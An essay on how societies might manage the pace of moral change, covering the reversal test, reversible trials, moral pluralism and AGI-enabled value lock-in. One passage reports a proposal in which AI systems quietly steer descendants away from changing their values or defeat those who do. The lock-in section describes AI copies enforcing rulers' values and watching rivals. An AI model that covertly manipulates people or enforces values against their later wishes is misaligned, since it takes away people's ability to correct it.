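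Chesterton reasoned that somebody must have had a reason to build a fence, because fences do not grow. But if Konkvistador is right, many moral norms developed without anyone designing them. A norm that spread by fashion may have no purpose to discover, and Chesterton's rule would still protect it. Burke's argument doesn't require a designer, but it does depend on something having weeded out harmful norms. Selection among societies may have done this, though only for norms that threatened a society's survival. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies that flourished, so a presumption in favour of whatever has lasted would have protected it too.

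Burke allowed exceptions to the presumption. He believed that a state needs some means of change to preserve itself, and in 1780 he drafted a code to regulate the slave trade and gradually end slavery. But for the slaves, a gradual end meant more years of slavery. When change is slow, the people whom the old norm harms often bear the burden, and they rarely decide how long everyone should wait.

Also, the presumption restrains only people who set out to reform something. The young villagers who moved to the city for work ended the duty to cousins without considering whether to keep it.

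### Is the present pace of change the best one?

People may also defend existing arrangements just because they are used to them. Psychologists call this irrational preference status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2% wanted to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% wanted to keep it, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

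To check for this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose asking someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something whether it would also be bad to decrease it. Anyone who answers yes must think the present level is better than any other level near it. Few levels can be better than all those near them, so that person needs to explain why the present one is.

Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence, but it also works for the pace of moral change. Suppose someone thinks that doubling the pace would be reckless and halving it would leave too many injustices in place. Nobody chose the present pace. It depends on things like how often people move house, how long they stay at school and what they watch. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these produced the best possible pace.

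Natural selection probably tuned the size of the human heart relative to the body, but modern schools and media are too recent for it to have tuned the pace of moral change. A better reason to leave the pace alone is that changing it could do harm, since a government might have to censor people to slow it down.

Bostrom and Ord's second thought experiment takes such costs into account. A poison in the water makes everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a permanent gene therapy that makes up the loss. When the poison later disappears, they become more intelligent than they were at the start unless they deliberately damage their brains. Hardly anyone would want to do that, which suggests higher intelligence was better all along. Similarly, suppose a new medium doubles the pace of moral change, and a country offsets this by requiring two votes, ten years apart, on any law about a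 moral question. When the medium goes out of fashion, the rule makes values change more slowly than they did originally. If people would still keep the rule, they must think the slower pace is better than the original one.

Someone could also argue that the risks of change outweigh its benefits. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because results may be better than expected as well as worse. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or science. But this example is less persuasive when applied to moral change, because the people who value the poetry are products of the change.

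The test also has a limit when people apply it to values themselves. Bostrom and Ord assume that we can judge a level of intelligence by its effects on other things we care about. But if the grandmother judges her concern for cousins by her own values, her present degree of concern is the best one by definition, not by coincidence. The test can therefore challenge her attachment to the present pace of change, but it challenges her values only if she admits they might be mistaken.

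### Keeping a way back

People who can't predict whether a change will be good can still try it and reverse it if it fails. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much this option can be worth. Suppose a town is considering whether to bring up all its children in shared nurseries. There is a 60% chance that the town will gain 10, measured by what its people now care about, and a 40% chance that it will lose 30. If the decision is permanent, its expected value is

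0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

The town should refuse. But if its people could notice a failure and undo it at a total cost of 5, the expected value would be

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4.

The town now has good reason to try the nurseries, although nobody has learned anything more about them.

This calculation assumes that the people who judge the result still care about the same things. Let q be the chance that a failed change also alters the judges so that they approve of the failure. They would then leave the nurseries in place and lose the full 30. The expected value becomes

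0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × [5 × (1 − q) + 30 × q] = 4 − 10q.

This reaches zero when q is 0.4. When q is 1, the value is back to −6, even though everyone in town would say the trial had succeeded.

Trial and error is therefore less safe for values than for policies. A new bus timetable hardly affects whether passengers want to get to work on time, so q is close to zero. But the children in the nurseries will become the next judges, and they may never have felt the love whose loss would count as a failure.

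The townspeople could reduce q by writing down beforehand what they would consider a failure. They could also ask outsiders to judge. Suppose q is 0.5, so the trial is worth −1. Suppose also that a neighbouring town that has kept its families together can order the nurseries to close, and has an independent 50% chance of coming to approve of a failure. Both towns would then approve of a failure only a quarter of the time, and the trial would be worth 4 − 10 × 0.25 = 1.5.

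But outside judges can make the opposite mistake. The neighbours might close successful nurseries because they find them strange, just as a panel of aristocrats might have reversed votes for servants. If this mistake also causes a loss of 5 and happens to a fraction r of successes, the trial is worth 1.5 − 9r. Its value falls to zero when the neighbours would close one in six successful nursery systems.

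### Trying many moralities

If different communities try different ways of living, each can judge the others from outside. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that MacAskill argues for a "morally exploratory world". He wants humanity to keep its options open and worries that a world government, or even rules made by the first space settlers, could close them. A writer in Prospect agrees, and recommends promoting reason, reflection and empathy rather than any particular political, sexual or religious morality.

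Variety would be especially useful if good moral arguments only slightly influence what people believe. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked MacAskill whether a thousand years of reflection would be dangerous if past moral progress had been luck. MacAskill replied that moral change is not generally a random walk, because the best arguments are one of the forces that shape it, though a weak one.

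Suppose this weak force gives any community a 55% chance of settling on the better of two moral views. A single world culture would then be right 55% of the time. If 101 communities decided independently, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. But if five decided independently and the rest copied them in equal numbers, the majority would be right only about 59% of the time. Having many communities therefore helps little if the same influences shape all their views, such as the same films and advice from the same AI assistant.

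Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticizes MacAskill for reducing political experiment to cultural and intellectual diversity. The only political experiment he mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China. The criticism is fair, because those cities mainly tested economic rules, whose effects on output and wages can appear within years. A moral experiment might take generations, and people would still have to agree on what counts as a good result.

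Another reviewer of MacAskill's book points out that openness is itself a controversial value, and that future generations may regret it. Parents who want their children never to hear a rival religion defended would lose something important in an exploratory world. Experiments also involve people who didn't choose to take part, such as the children of adults who join a commune with harsh rules. A right to leave would protect some of these children once they grew up, but it would also favour communities that people find attractive, which may not be the ones with the best values.

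### Limiting how far values can move

Communities that experiment could still all end up far from where humanity started, especially once parents can edit their children's genes. An AI engineer writing on LessWrong looks for a way to prevent this in a world where extremely capable AI systems serve whatever people want. He borrows the idea of a regulariser, a term that engineers add to a system's goal to draw it towards the solutions they prefer.

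He considers several simple versions first. An AI could serve only "unmodified" human values, but every upbringing modifies them, and the closest thing to a natural upbringing is one in a band of hunter-gatherers. It could serve the values of the late 2020s, but people then will hardly have thought about technologies that arrive centuries later. It could also average people's values over a long period, but this would only slow the change.

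Slowing value drift only delays it. In a random walk, halving the size of each step means that a value takes four times as long to drift equally far. Something has to keep pulling values back for them to stay near where they started, as human nature may do now.

The engineer tentatively proposes anchoring values to biology. The AI would serve people's current values and use their evolved instincts to break ties. If people altered the inherited part of their values, the AI would respect the change only if the altered people would be at least as well adapted to living as Stone Age hunter-gatherers in some natural habitat. It would not respect value changes made with brain implants. Culture could keep changing freely.

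In the engineer's first example, psychopathy is largely genetic and society edits it out of the population. Natural selection would bring it back, because a few psychopaths can always exploit a trusting majority. So the AI would ignore the edit and keep giving weight to what the 2% to 4% of people who would have been psychopaths would have wanted. In his second example, society edits people so that they can dehumanise only groups that have already dehumanised somebody. The engineer thinks tribes with this trait could outcompete tribes without it, so the AI would accept the change.

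The first example exposes a serious problem, since few people would want an AI to consider the wishes of psychopaths who don't exist. Bostrom and Ord note that a capacity for cruelty and cheating may well have helped our ancestors reproduce, though it is disastrous for human welfare. A value isn't worth keeping just because it helped our ancestors survive. The proposal also wouldn't stop cultural drift, since the duty to cousins could vanish and slavery could return without any change in human genes.

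The limit would last only if no later generation could repeal it. The engineer accepts that AI systems would have to quietly steer descendants away from changing their minds, or defeat those who did. This resembles the rule over descendants that C. S. Lewis feared, although it would leave them free to shape their culture. The engineer says he is not certain what the right thing to do is.

### When a state takes charge

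Someone has to set any enforced limit, and rulers have often tried to decide what their subjects should believe. Forethought lists several examples. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. A ruler who builds the power to enforce a morality may soon be succeeded by someone who uses that power to enforce the opposite one.

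The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement led by Pol Pot, took over Cambodia in 1975. It banned religious practice, treated Buddhist monks as parasites, and tried to replace loyalty to family with loyalty to the party, which called itself "the Organisation". Officials separated many families into work brigades, made people eat in communal halls, and encouraged children to inform on their parents. By most estimates, between 1.5 and 2 million people out of about 8 million died from execution, hunger, overwork or disease.

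Vietnam invaded and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979. Survivors searched for their relatives, and communities rebuilt their temples. The constitution of 1993 made Buddhism the state religion. Less than four years of terror had changed what people dared to do much more than what they valued. A longer attempt might have succeeded, because a generation raised in the brigades might have come to accept them. Persecution can eliminate a set of beliefs if it kills enough people and continues for long enough, as it did with the Cathars.

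The case also shows that it can be misleading to say "society" steers its values. A small group of leaders chose the values, and ordinary Cambodians had no way to reject them. The leaders also purged their own party, including officials who might have told them that the programme was failing. Reversal fails in the nursery example because the people judging the result come to approve of it. In Cambodia, the government silenced or killed those who might have objected, and the correction had to come from a foreign army.

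### Steering too hard

A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign army to fear, and AI could remove other obstacles to permanent rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

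The argument has three parts. First, rulers could store a detailed record of their values, perhaps as a complete artificial mind, and keep many copies with error correction. Second, they could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to share those values. If a new question arose, or the rulers suspected a system had drifted, they could start fresh copies of the original mind and have them decide by majority vote. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed an institution run this way, it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them.

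Finnveden and colleagues claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that people will learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Even then, an AI's values might change as it kept learning. An extremely cautious institution could prevent this by forbidding any reasoning that might alter its values, which would end moral philosophy.

Forethought's 2025 essay on path-dependence (the lasting effects of events that could easily have gone differently) describes how lock-in could begin with much smaller ambitions. Leaders who can secure their power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they would have about a 35% chance of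 surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halved each period, they would have about an 81% chance of ruling for ever.

Values could be locked in even without a tyrant. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on young people growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. Well-meaning parents who could choose their children's preferences might remove this source of change. People who could edit their own minds might also face pressure to prove their loyalty by making their hatred of some opinion permanent. Fear of value drift would give them another reason to do so.

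Some protection against change is still reasonable. MacAskill notes that it might seem reckless to leave open the possibility of a future fascist takeover, and *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive. But a fascist who feared democracy could use the same argument. Locking in only a ban on slavery is much less risky than locking in a complete moral code, because people can still debate and correct their other moral judgements.

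MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-term future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal estimate, and it depends heavily on AGI arriving soon.

### How the strategies compare

| Strategy | What people need to know | What it protects | How it fails |
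|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inherited norms | Which norms have lasted, and what they are for | Norms that work for reasons nobody can state | Harmful norms survive too, and unplanned change continues |
| Apply the reversal test | Whether both more and less of something would be bad | Judgement, against mere habit | It cannot challenge values that people use as their own standard |
| Make reversible changes | What a failure would look like | The chance to go back | The change alters the people who judge it |
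| Try many moralities | How each community is doing | Variety and outside judges | Communities copy each other, and children bear the cost of failures |
| Limit how far values move | Which starting point deserves protection | Inherited human nature | Bad instincts survive, and descendants cannot repeal the limit |
| Enforce or lock in a morality | Which values are right | The values of whoever holds power | Mistakes become very hard or impossible to correct |

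People could combine several of these strategies. For example, a few towns could volunteer to try shared nurseries while the rest kept their families together. The towns could agree beforehand on what would count as a failure, and a law could guarantee that parents and grown children were free to leave. But the towns could not combine a reversible trial with a permanent limit on the same value. If an AI enforced the limit against everyone's later wishes, people who discovered that it was a mistake could not remove it.
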